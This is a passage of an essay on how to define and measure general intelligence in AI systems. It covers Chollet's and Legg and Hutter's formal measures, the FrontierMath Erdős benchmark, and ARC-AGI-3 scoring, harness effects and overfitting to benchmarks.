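The sum includes only courses of training that succeed, so a system that learns the task half the time gets about half the credit. Nobody can calculate I for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given output. Chollet uses the formula to work out what a fair test would have to control for, and suggests that researchers look for computable approximations.

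### Ten examples or ten million

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. Two systems each start with 100 of those bits and reach the same skill. The fast learner needs ten examples, each with 90 bits of relevant information that it absorbs at once. The slow learner needs ten million examples, each with an average of one relevant bit that it has not yet absorbed. Developers have written the whole solution into a third system. To keep the arithmetic simple, ω, θ and p(C) are all 1.

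| | Fast learner | Slow learner | Programmed solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 10 | 10,000,000 | 0 |
| Priors, P | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Experience, E | 0.9 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Generalisation difficulty, GD | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| GD / (P + E) | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0 |

The fast learner used a millionth as many examples as the slow one but scores only about 10,000 times as high, because the formula counts information instead of examples. Giving both learners the same generalisation difficulty favours the slow one, because its ten million examples would probably cover most of the situations in the test and leave less to generalise. The programmed system scores zero because it has the skill from the start and doesn't need to adapt.

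### Achieving goals in many environments

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, had already published a formal measure of intelligence with Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reviewed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

In their framework, an agent takes actions, and an environment responds with observations and a number called the reward. One of their examples is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good learner will notice and change its guess. Their measure adds up the agent's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate, provided the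 total reward is never more than 1:

Υ = sum over environments μ of [ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ) ]

V(μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the same kind of quantity as Chollet's H. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight, so the weight is about one in a thousand at 10 bits and about one in a million at 20 bits.

The weights apply Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this use of the razor. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that K depends on the programming language used to measure it, and that changing the language can change which of two agents ranks higher. Like Chollet's formula, theirs cannot be calculated. *An Approximation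 of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), an attempt at a usable version, calls this the measure's major downside.

Both definitions give a low rating to a system that excels at only one task. Deep Blue scores very badly on universal intelligence because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter show that it would score lower than a very simple program that records which actions have led to rewards and usually repeats them, since that program can exploit easy patterns in many environments.

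The two definitions differ in how they treat efficiency. Legg and Hutter's measure partly reflects learning speed, because an agent may miss rewards while it works out what to do. They point out that it tests how quickly an agent learns from past data. But it does not lower an agent's score for prior preparation. Two agents that earn the same rewards in every environment have the same universal intelligence, even if one learns each environment quickly and the other relies on strategies its developers spent years building in. Chollet's formula scores them differently because it counts those strategies as priors.

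### Adaptation with limited resources

Other researchers make scarcity part of the definition. Legg and Hutter quote Pei Wang, who in 1995 defined intelligence as the ability "to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". On this view, a machine with complete knowledge, or enough time to try every possibility, would not need intelligence. In more recent work on AGI, Michael Timothy Bennett also defines intelligence in terms of adaptation.

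Legg and Hutter reject such conditions as unnecessary or wrong. If limits on computation are an unavoidable part of reality, the definition need not mention them. If they are avoidable, it would be odd to call an enormously powerful machine unintelligent because it had few limits. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

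The rat is a good argument against dividing intelligence by brain size or electricity use. It is less convincing against counting experience, because people do judge a student who masters a subject in a month to be quicker than one who takes three years. Chollet's main formula is consistent with both judgements, since it counts information and leaves out computation, time and energy, which he mentions as possible additions. Without them, a system that learned a game from ten examples by testing a billion candidate programs would look very efficient despite using a lot of computing power.

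### Whether skill can be bought

Chollet's case for controlling priors and experience can be set out in four steps:

1. Developers can increase a system's skill at a task by adding data or built-in knowledge, without improving its ability to learn anything else.
2. A measure of skill alone therefore does not reveal the process that produced the skill.
3. Intelligence is a property of that process.
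4. A test of intelligence must therefore control for priors and experience.

Chollet's simplest example of gaining skill through data alone is a program that stores video game situations, each with a good response. In a new situation, it copies the response from the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations it can play very well, but more data never improves its ability to generalise. He also cites OpenAI Five, which had the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice at the game Dota 2 and beat top players. Once OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

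This argument applies only to tasks that developers can identify and practise in advance. Practice may not be enough for messier tasks. Chollet cites a finding that 30 million driving situations were not enough for a neural network to learn to drive by imitation. If practice alone cannot produce skill at such tasks, a system that is skilled at many of them must be able to generalise. Published benchmarks, however, consist of tasks that developers can identify and practise in advance. Developers can also train a system to have broad skill one field at a time, with separate material for chemistry, law and programming.

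Performance can be evidence of the process behind it, as a critic of the second step might argue, but only alongside information about the preparation. We never observe the process directly in people either. We infer their intelligence from what they do, and can do so only because we know roughly how much practice they could have had. With similar information about a machine, a wide enough variety of performances might support the same inference. Chess shows why performance alone is not enough. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell noted that human chess involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 without most of these abilities.

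The third step answers the objection that people care about what a system can do, regardless of how it came to do it. Legg and Hutter take this view, and a patient who needs a correct diagnosis would probably agree. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when the task itself is the goal. He thinks the process of acquiring skill matters when a system has to handle situations its developers did not plan for. This is a good reply, but it makes the process important mainly as a guide to future performance. If skill scores predicted success on new tasks just as well as measures of that process, a buyer could ignore the process.

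Chollet also appeals to the meaning of the word "intelligence". If an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the solution as a program, Chollet says the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. Legg and Hutter would also give such a program a low score, because it could do nothing else. They disagree with Chollet only about a system that performs well on almost every task because it was prepared for them.

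### Experts and stored knowledge

Research on expertise poses a problem for the conclusion that tests should control for priors and experience. In a 1973 study, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to players for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct the boards. A master remembered far more than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but had little or no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Much of the master's strength seemed to come from recognising familiar patterns. Doctors and physicists also rely on patterns they have learned. A test that excludes stored knowledge may therefore leave out much of how intelligent people solve problems.

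Chollet can reply that a test can control for the master's knowledge and still let her use every pattern she knows, as long as the test accounts for how she acquired them. This answers the objection in principle, but his formula then has a surprising consequence.

Suppose a beginner and an experienced chemist both learn a new laboratory technique. The beginner starts with 10% of the solution and gets the other 90% from training. With a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, the beginner scores 0.5. The chemist starts with 60% and gets the other 40% from training. Because she already knows so much, her generalisation difficulty is lower, say 0.2, which gives her a score of 0.2. She is therefore rated as less intelligent, even though she learned the technique from less than half as much new information.

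This makes sense if the aim is to measure the learning process separately from what it has already produced. Legg and Hutter have a similar intuition about children, who learn quickly but lack an adult's knowledge. They write that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence. But an employer who wants somebody to learn the technique by Friday should choose the chemist. An efficiency score that adjusts for all previous knowledge is a poor guide to how quickly a system will learn its next task.

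Measuring human experience is also difficult. Chen warns against definitions that rely on words such as "memory", which can mean different things for people and machines. "Experience" has the same problem. A child's experience includes years of seeing and touching things, while a language model's consists largely of text, and no agreed method converts one into the other. Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, and would base tests of human-like intelligence on knowledge that people seem to have from birth or early childhood, such as an understanding of objects, small numbers and simple geometry. Testers cannot remove the vast amount of other knowledge a language model has absorbed, so they need problems on which it gives little help.

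### What makes a problem new

Chollet requires a test task to be new to the developers as well as to the system. A developer who knows the task in advance can program a solution or collect practice material, even if the system has never seen that exact task. Outsiders have trouble checking whether a task was new when a company does not disclose its training data.

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up each reply in a gigantic table. In the test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging written messages. Block's machine could not exist, because a 100-word conversation using a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^400 forms, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

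Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. Chollet's formula gives a score of zero to Block's machine, which stores all its answers in advance, because those answers count as priors. Even a question that nobody has asked before is not new to this machine. Novelty depends on how a problem relates to what a system has stored, so testers cannot establish it just by writing questions that nobody has published.

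Real models cannot store every answer, so they must generalise to some extent. A puzzle similar in type to the training data shows how hard it is to tell how far. The C-Test, an intelligence test by José Hernández-Orallo that Legg and Hutter describe, includes letter sequences such as this one:

a, a, z, c, y, e, x, ?

The answer is g. Two sequences alternate, one running backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and the other moving forward two letters at a time (a, c, e, g). Now consider another:

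b, m, a, o, z, q, y, ?

The answer is s. A model that trained on the first sequence could not have memorised the answer to the second, but it could use the same method. Someone who did not know the training data could not tell whether the model had discovered the method or applied one it learned in training. For a related reason, Chollet criticises tests whose questions all come from one program. A developer who works out how the program makes its questions can solve them all.

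A tester could learn more by gradually changing the structure of the puzzles, for instance by combining three sequences, then adding a rule that changes halfway through. A model that relies on one practised method should fail early in the series. But if a model solved a later puzzle, the tester would not know whether it had generalised more widely or had been trained on a wider range of puzzles.

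### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Unsolved research problems seem to avoid this difficulty, because their answers cannot be in the training data. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark of such problems, made for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The benchmark consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all still unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. If a person solved any of them, the solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

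A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting on other AI proofs, explains that this check removes the need to trust the model, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. Bloom reviewed the statements that Epoch AI had translated into Lean with the help of AI. Each model had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

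A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets.

| | Problems solved by Astra | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per problem, $300 limit | 2 of 68 | about $20,000 |
| All attempts | 5 of 68 | over $220,000 |

One of the problems Astra solved concerns infinite graphs in which any finite piece can be made bipartite by removing a few lines. The number of lines that may be removed grows with the size of the piece. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that, however slowly this number grows, such a graph could still need infinitely many colours to ensure that no two joined points share a colour. Astra proved that three colours are enough if the number grows slowly enough. It solved the problem in all six attempts, and the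 proofs seem to use three distinct arguments. This is some further evidence against recall, since a model that had memorised a proof would be more likely to repeat it.

However, solving an open problem does not always require a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions often combine existing techniques, and that a small change everybody had missed may solve even a famous problem. Bloom thinks a solution to one of his 68 problems would very probably contain important new ideas, but says mathematicians need time to judge. They have found striking ideas in some AI proofs. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and related techniques solved other important problems within days.

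A problem can also appear unsolved when a solution has already been published. In October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that the model had found existing solutions in papers he did not know about. This was useful, but it showed skill at searching the literature rather than solving new problems. Bloom chose well-studied problems for the benchmark, which makes such a mistake less likely.

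Problems also stop being new once their solutions are published. By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Future models may train on these proofs. Epoch AI can leave out problems solved before a model's training data ends, but this makes the benchmark smaller.

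The results count against Chollet's 2019 view that deep-learning systems work much like a lookup table, retrieving the nearest stored example. Astra's proofs required long chains of reasoning on questions that specialists had failed to settle. But the benchmark does not control for priors or experience, as his definition requires. Astra had already trained on a lot of mathematics, and it could consult 476,000 papers during the test. Its success is evidence that it can invent as well as recall, but not that it learns efficiently.

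A score of 3% is equally weak evidence of low intelligence. Mathematicians had failed to solve the problems for years, and no human took the test under the same limits. Models also had to write their proofs in Lean, which can be a huge task. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page AI proof that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result missing from the standard library.

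### A model whose knowledge stops in 1911

Demis Hassabis has proposed another way to guarantee that a problem is new to a model. Developers would train the model only on knowledge from before 1911, so it could not have read about general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. They would then see whether the model could come up with the theory itself.

Success would be impressive, though some of the ingredients already existed. Einstein had recognised the link between gravity and acceleration in 1907, mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. The model would still have to connect these ideas and work out the equations. Testers would need to avoid prompts that reveal the connection, such as asking how curved space might explain Mercury's orbit, because these would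 give away much of the discovery.

A model's failure to discover general relativity would show much less than success. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to discover it, and nobody concludes that they lacked general intelligence. The surviving text from before 1911 is also far smaller than the training data of a leading model, so a weak result might be due to a shortage of data. Developers would also have to remove wrongly dated books and any introductions or footnotes added later, since a single modern preface could reveal the answer.

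Models with early training cutoffs are feasible. Researchers in Zurich have announced Ranke-4B, a family of small models for historical research whose training text stops at set dates, the earliest in 1913. Such models could also take easier tests than rediscovering general relativity. Newspapers began printing crosswords in 1913, so testers could teach crosswords to a model with an earlier cutoff and count the examples it needed. This would measure how efficiently the model learns as well as whether it can learn something new. The test would be imperfect, because older word puzzles might give the model a head start.

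### Work that a judge keeps secret

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge designs several days of work to do on a computer with internet access. Ng would not restrict the model's knowledge, but neither the machine nor the human test-taker would know the task in advance. The judge might train the test-taker as a call centre operator and have it take calls, with feedback along the way. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

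The secrecy keeps developers from tuning their models to the test, and the training period lets the machine learn on the job. A judge who suspects that a machine is relying on a practised routine can check by changing the work.

But a secret task may not be new to the machine. A language model has probably been trained on many customer service conversations, and its developers may have prepared it for call centre work without knowing that a judge would choose it. Ng also asks only whether the machine does the job as well as a skilled person, so a machine that could already do the work and one that learned it in two days would both pass. To measure efficiency, the judge would have to test both at the start and record how quickly they improved.

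The result would also depend on the judge. Legg and Hutter mention a Turing test in which a judge mistook a person for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare." Judges who assess work have clearer evidence, but one judge might choose call centre work and another architectural drawing. A fair comparison between two systems would need many judges and many jobs, and each trial would take days.

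A tester can limit experience on the task itself much more easily with the short puzzles of Chollet's benchmark, ARC-AGI, than with a job that lasts several days.

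## The ARC-AGI tests of adaptation

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019, together with his definition of intelligence. Every puzzle has its own rule, which the test-taker must find from a few examples. This invented puzzle is easier than most real ones but works the same way. Letters stand for colours and dots for empty cells.

| Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | Test grid |
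|---|---|---|---|---|
| R R · · | B B · · | · · · Y | · · · · | · · · R |
| R · · B | B · · · | · G · · | · Y · · | B B · · |
| · · · · | · · · · | G G · · | Y Y · · | B B · · |

In both examples, the larger shape takes the colour of the smaller one, and the smaller one disappears. In the test grid, the blue square should therefore turn red and the single red cell disappear. The test-taker has to produce the entire new grid.

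According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a real puzzle has at least two examples and typically three. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours, and the test-taker gets two attempts at each test grid.

The puzzles assume only core knowledge, the early-childhood understanding that Chollet proposes as the basis for such tests. Solving the invented puzzle requires recognizing objects and comparing their sizes, so nothing a model has read about chemistry or law will help.

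The organisers keep some puzzles hidden so that developers cannot prepare for them. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private puzzles and 120 fully private ones. The organisers test commercial models on the semi-private set because the puzzles must be sent over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. They reserve the fully private set for final scoring in their competitions.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules. A puzzle may need several steps of reasoning, or contain a symbol whose meaning the test-taker has to infer. The invented puzzle would be closer to this level if a grey frame around the grid reversed the rule, so that colours passed from the larger shape to the smaller. People take about 300 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

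### Playing a game without instructions

The grid puzzles give the test-taker all the evidence at the start, but in ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, players have to gather it themselves. They see a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody tells them what the controls do or how to win. The grid changes only when the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help.

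Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe some of the public games, including LS20, in which the player carries a symbol and must make it match a target. On the second level, the player must rotate the symbol and reach the goal before running out of energy, and each refuelling station works only once. On the third level, an object changes the symbol's colour. By the fifth level, the object that rotates the symbol is moving, so the player must time the contact while watching the energy supply. A player who reached the third level without understanding rotation would soon struggle.

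Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the games test four abilities: exploring, building a model of how the game works, identifying the goal, and planning how to reach it. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar signs, such as green for "go". They also tried up to a million random moves on each level after the first to make sure nobody could win it by luck.

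To test whether two games were really different, the designers looked for one program that could solve both. If that program was less than half as long as two separate solutions put together, the games had too much in common. This is a practical version of Chollet's idea that novelty depends on how much of a solution one already has. However, the test compares the games only with each other, not with a model's training data.

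There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. The public games are easier and leave out many of the mechanics in the hidden games, so practising on them should help less than practising on the public grid puzzles did.

### How the ARC-AGI-3 score works

ARC-AGI-3 uses a score called relative human action efficiency. For each level, let h be the human baseline, which is the number of moves that a typical successful player needed, and let a be the number of moves the system needs. The level score is

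S = (h / a)²

up to a cap, and zero if the system does not finish the level. If the human baseline is 10 moves, the scores are:

| Moves the system needs | h / a | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1% |

The ARC Prize Foundation squares the ratio because it thinks a system that needs twice as many moves as a person should get much less than half the credit. The cap keeps a system from getting a huge score by finding a trick that completes a level in two moves. The text of the April 2026 version of *ARC-AGI-3* puts the maximum score for a level at 115%, but its formula limits h / a to 1.15 and then squares it, which gives 132%.

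Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, and the game score is the weighted average:

E = sum over levels of (level number × S) / sum of level numbers

A game score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the system finished. In a five-level game, the weights add up to 15, so a system that finishes only the first three levels can score at most (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%. The final result is the average of all the game scores.

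This rule can rank a system that never finishes a game above one that does. A system that finishes the first three of five levels as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck scores 40%, while one that finishes all five but needs twice as many moves as a person scores 25%.

To save money, the Foundation ends a run when the system has used five times the human number of moves on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level that takes so long would earn less than 4%. But players must finish the levels in order, so a system that is slow on an early level also can't attempt the later ones, which count for more. The table's last row could not occur in an official test, because the run would end after 50 moves.

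### Scores from 2020 to late 2026

Language models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 for years, even as they grew much larger. In 2020 the winner of the first public competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5% through test-time training, in which a model adjusts its weights using a puzzle's examples before answering. OpenAI's o3, which wrote out long chains of reasoning, scored above 75% at the end of that year.

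Scores fell again on ARC-AGI-2. The winning entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles for $0.20 each. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle. Poetiq, an AI company, increased the score to 54% with a harness that made the model check and revise its answers, but this raised the cost to $31 per puzzle. During 2026 the leading models came close to the maximum on both grid tests.

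On ARC-AGI-3 the rise took about six months. Its scores are for the semi-private games.

| Date | Model | Harness | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 0.50% | |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | None | 0.40% | |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | None | 0.20% | |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | Standard | 62.7% | $26,098 |
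| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | $18,817 |

The Astra results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September. EconoTimes still reported the same two scores in late October.

A system could score 62.7%, for example, by finishing every level with about 26% more moves than a person, or by playing 63% of the games perfectly and failing the rest at the first level. A score of 99.9% is easier to interpret, because a system can reach it only by finishing nearly every level about as efficiently as the human baseline. Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, presumably with the Provider Adapter.

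The launch scores understated the models' abilities. In a trial competition in the summer of 2025, a small neural network scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It learned which moves would change the picture and explored widely to find a winning combination by chance. The large language models that scored under 1% in March 2026 had much broader knowledge, but they had no tools and little means of keeping track of a long game.

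### Two harnesses and two scores

The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. Both runs used the same model on the same games.

Better memory helped more than additional reasoning did. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the Standard harness. On the games that Astra solved in both, the adapter also used 49% fewer tokens, the small chunks of text that models process and companies charge for.

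Extra reasoning did help in the Standard harness, and it made the run cheaper.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

Astra needed fewer moves when it thought harder about each one, so it called the model less often.

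Constantin's title overstates the case. The adapter contains no information about the games, so it cannot have solved them for the model. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already made the case for these features, describing tests with GPT-5.6 Sol. Tripling the 7.8% that Sol scored in the Standard harness would give only about 23%, so most of the gap between Sol and Astra must come from the models. But Constantin is right that many news reports mixed two different tests when they compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%.

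A comparison with human players is a good argument for counting the adapter score as a fair measure of what Astra can do. A human player remembers why she made her last move. If the testers erased her thoughts after every turn and let her keep only a notepad, she would play worse, but that wouldn't mean she had become less intelligent. The Standard score is more useful for comparing models from different companies, because each model gets the same simple interface. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

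The Foundation's original policy was stricter. In April it said its official scores would use no harness, because a truly general system should not need outside help with a new task. It had good reason to distrust harnesses built for the benchmark. A team at Duke University developed one using three of the public games, and the Foundation tried it on others. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness had apparently captured strategies for some kinds of game. This criticism applies much less to the Provider Adapter, because it is a general feature of OpenAI's service.

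### Practice on similar puzzles

A hidden test set protects against memorised answers, but it does not stop developers from training on similar puzzles. Chollet and colleagues argue that developers did this with ARC-AGI-1 and 2. The organisers based the public and hidden puzzles on much the same ideas. A developer can have a model invent and solve more puzzles of the same kind, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, a hidden puzzle will probably resemble one the model has practised.

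Chollet and colleagues call this knowledge-dependent overfitting. The model can adapt to puzzles it has never seen, but only in areas that its training covers well. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples and fails on anything else. The researchers think the knowledge-dependent kind limits AI reasoning in general. By their account, the systems of 2025 could reliably automate a task if their training covered the subject and software could check the answers, which is why mathematics and programming advanced so quickly.

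Chollet and colleagues' evidence includes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The testers gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours, but it wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", matching the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. This is convincing evidence that the model had trained on ARC-AGI material. It is weaker evidence that the training explains the model's score, since someone could know the colours from reading about the benchmark and still be unable to solve the puzzles. They concede that they cannot measure how large the effect is or tell whether developers caused it deliberately.

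Small specialised systems show more directly how far practice can go. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that the company trained only on ARC data. It reportedly solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles after roughly four hours on one graphics processor. That is close to the lower of o3's scores on a hidden set, but o3 could also write programs and answer questions about history. The specialised model solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2.

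Another small system, CompressARC, has no training before it starts a puzzle. It adjusts its 76,000 parameters using only that puzzle, searching for the shortest description that accounts for the examples. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes on each. Cognizant's model scored higher, but CompressARC used almost no prior experience, so it could be the more intelligent of the two by Chollet's definition. An ARC-AGI-1 score is only the share of puzzles solved, so it doesn't account for how much preparation a system had.

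The designers of ARC-AGI-3 responded by making the hidden games unlike the public ones. The Foundation also wants its official scores to exclude systems that developers have specially prepared on the public games or similar ones. It can refuse custom harnesses, but it can't inspect a company's training data. A laboratory could commission thousands of short games with unexplained rules, and outsiders would see only that its model was good at such games. Only OpenAI could say how much of Astra's improvement came from such practice.

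### Right answers from the wrong rule

A test-taker can also get the right answer without finding the intended rule. In the invented puzzle, the smaller shape touches the right-hand edge in both examples and in the test grid, so someone might conclude that the shape at the right-hand edge gives its colour to the other one and disappears. This rule produces the correct answer here. But if the test grid were reversed, with the blue square on the right, the rule would wrongly turn the single red cell blue and delete the square.

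In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Melanie Mitchell and colleagues looked for such shortcuts using ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles built around simple ideas such as inside and outside. They asked both people and models to state the rule as well as give the answer. When the models received the grids as text, the best of them were about as accurate as people. But their rules matched the intended idea much less often than people's did, and many relied on superficial patterns, so accuracy alone overstated the models' understanding. When the models received pictures instead, their answers were much less accurate, but a good share of their rules were right, so accuracy alone understated their understanding.

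A stated rule is imperfect evidence, because people and models do not always describe accurately how they reached an answer. An unintended rule is not always a mistake, since the puzzle may be ambiguous if the rule fits every example. A better test is to change the situation and see whether the rule still works, which the levels of ARC-AGI-3 do to some extent.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games, along with the models' reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The models often noticed correctly what one move did but misunderstood the game as a whole. They also mistook new games for familiar ones, or finished an early level without learning anything that helped on the next. A player with the wrong rule can pass the first level by luck but will usually fail later levels, which count more toward the score.

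### Programs that model a game

ARC Prize reports the opposite behaviour in Astra, which turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models. It wrote their mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to record the state of play and plan its moves. This suggests that Astra was working from an explicit theory of each game, not just trying moves until something worked. However, the evidence comes from the model's written reasoning, not from an experiment that removed the shorthand to see whether the score fell.

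Zeng and colleagues did run experiments of this kind on other models. Their harness, Schema, has a model write a program that predicts what each move will do. The harness checks the program against every move so far, then lets the model use the program to search for a plan without making moves in the real game. When the harness carries out the plan in the real game, it stops at the first wrong prediction so that the model can correct the program.

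With Schema, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the 25 public games and used 57% as many moves as the human baseline. In Anthropic's coding harness, it scored 58.7%. Zeng and colleagues then tested Schema's parts on the ten longest games, using Claude Opus 4.8.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without checking the program against past moves | 62.3% |
| Without planning inside the program | 59.2% |
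| With a description in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without stopping at wrong predictions | 52.4% |

The part that makes the model detect its errors was the most useful. In LS20, a version without this part treated refuelling stations as reusable. It made 42 more moves after the first failed prediction, went back to an empty station, and ran out of energy.

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, reached a different conclusion about programs. He compared four versions of an agent built on Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, on the same public games. The simplest version only had to keep a written description of each game, though it could also run short scripts. The most elaborate had to maintain a program, simplify it regularly, and check that it reproduced every recorded picture exactly, with templates and checking programs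 that Rodionov supplied. Neither version carried anything over from one game to the next.

| Model and reasoning effort | Written description | Program with checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0% | 98.8% |

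The version with checks did best every time, but using a better model usually made a larger difference. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all 183 levels with only a written description, using 41% fewer moves than the human baseline. A program mainly seems to help models that would otherwise lose track of their discoveries. Each version played each game only once per setting, so small differences may be luck. The runs with GPT-5.6 Sol also used a later version of the software.

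The starting scores in the two studies also differ. In Zeng and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.3% in ordinary Codex at maximum effort. Rodionov's written-description agent also ran on Codex, with the same model, effort and games, and scored 96.0%. Much of the difference probably comes from his instructions and the program that sent them, which reminded the model to update its description and analyse its failures. A gap of more than 30 points between two setups of the same model makes it risky to treat any score as a fixed property of a model.

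All these scores are for the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. GPT-5.6 Sol also came out after the games became public. Rodionov removed the benchmark's name and blocked web searches, but a model might still recognise a game from its appearance. He therefore claims only that agents have nearly exhausted the public set. Astra's results on the semi-private games are better evidence that a model can build such theories for games it has not seen.

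### What the number of moves leaves out

Only moves that affect the game count toward the score, so a system can reason for hours, write programs and simulate thousands of possible moves between two real ones without losing points. People who succeeded in the ARC-AGI-3 trials took a median of 8.1 minutes per attempt, while Rodionov's agents took a median of almost four and a half hours per game.

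Astra's best run also cost more than human participants did, averaging about $342 per game over the 55 semi-private games, compared with roughly $20 per game for a participant's fee and bonus. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity a human brain uses for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent, though comparing raw electricity with the price of a commercial service favours the brain.

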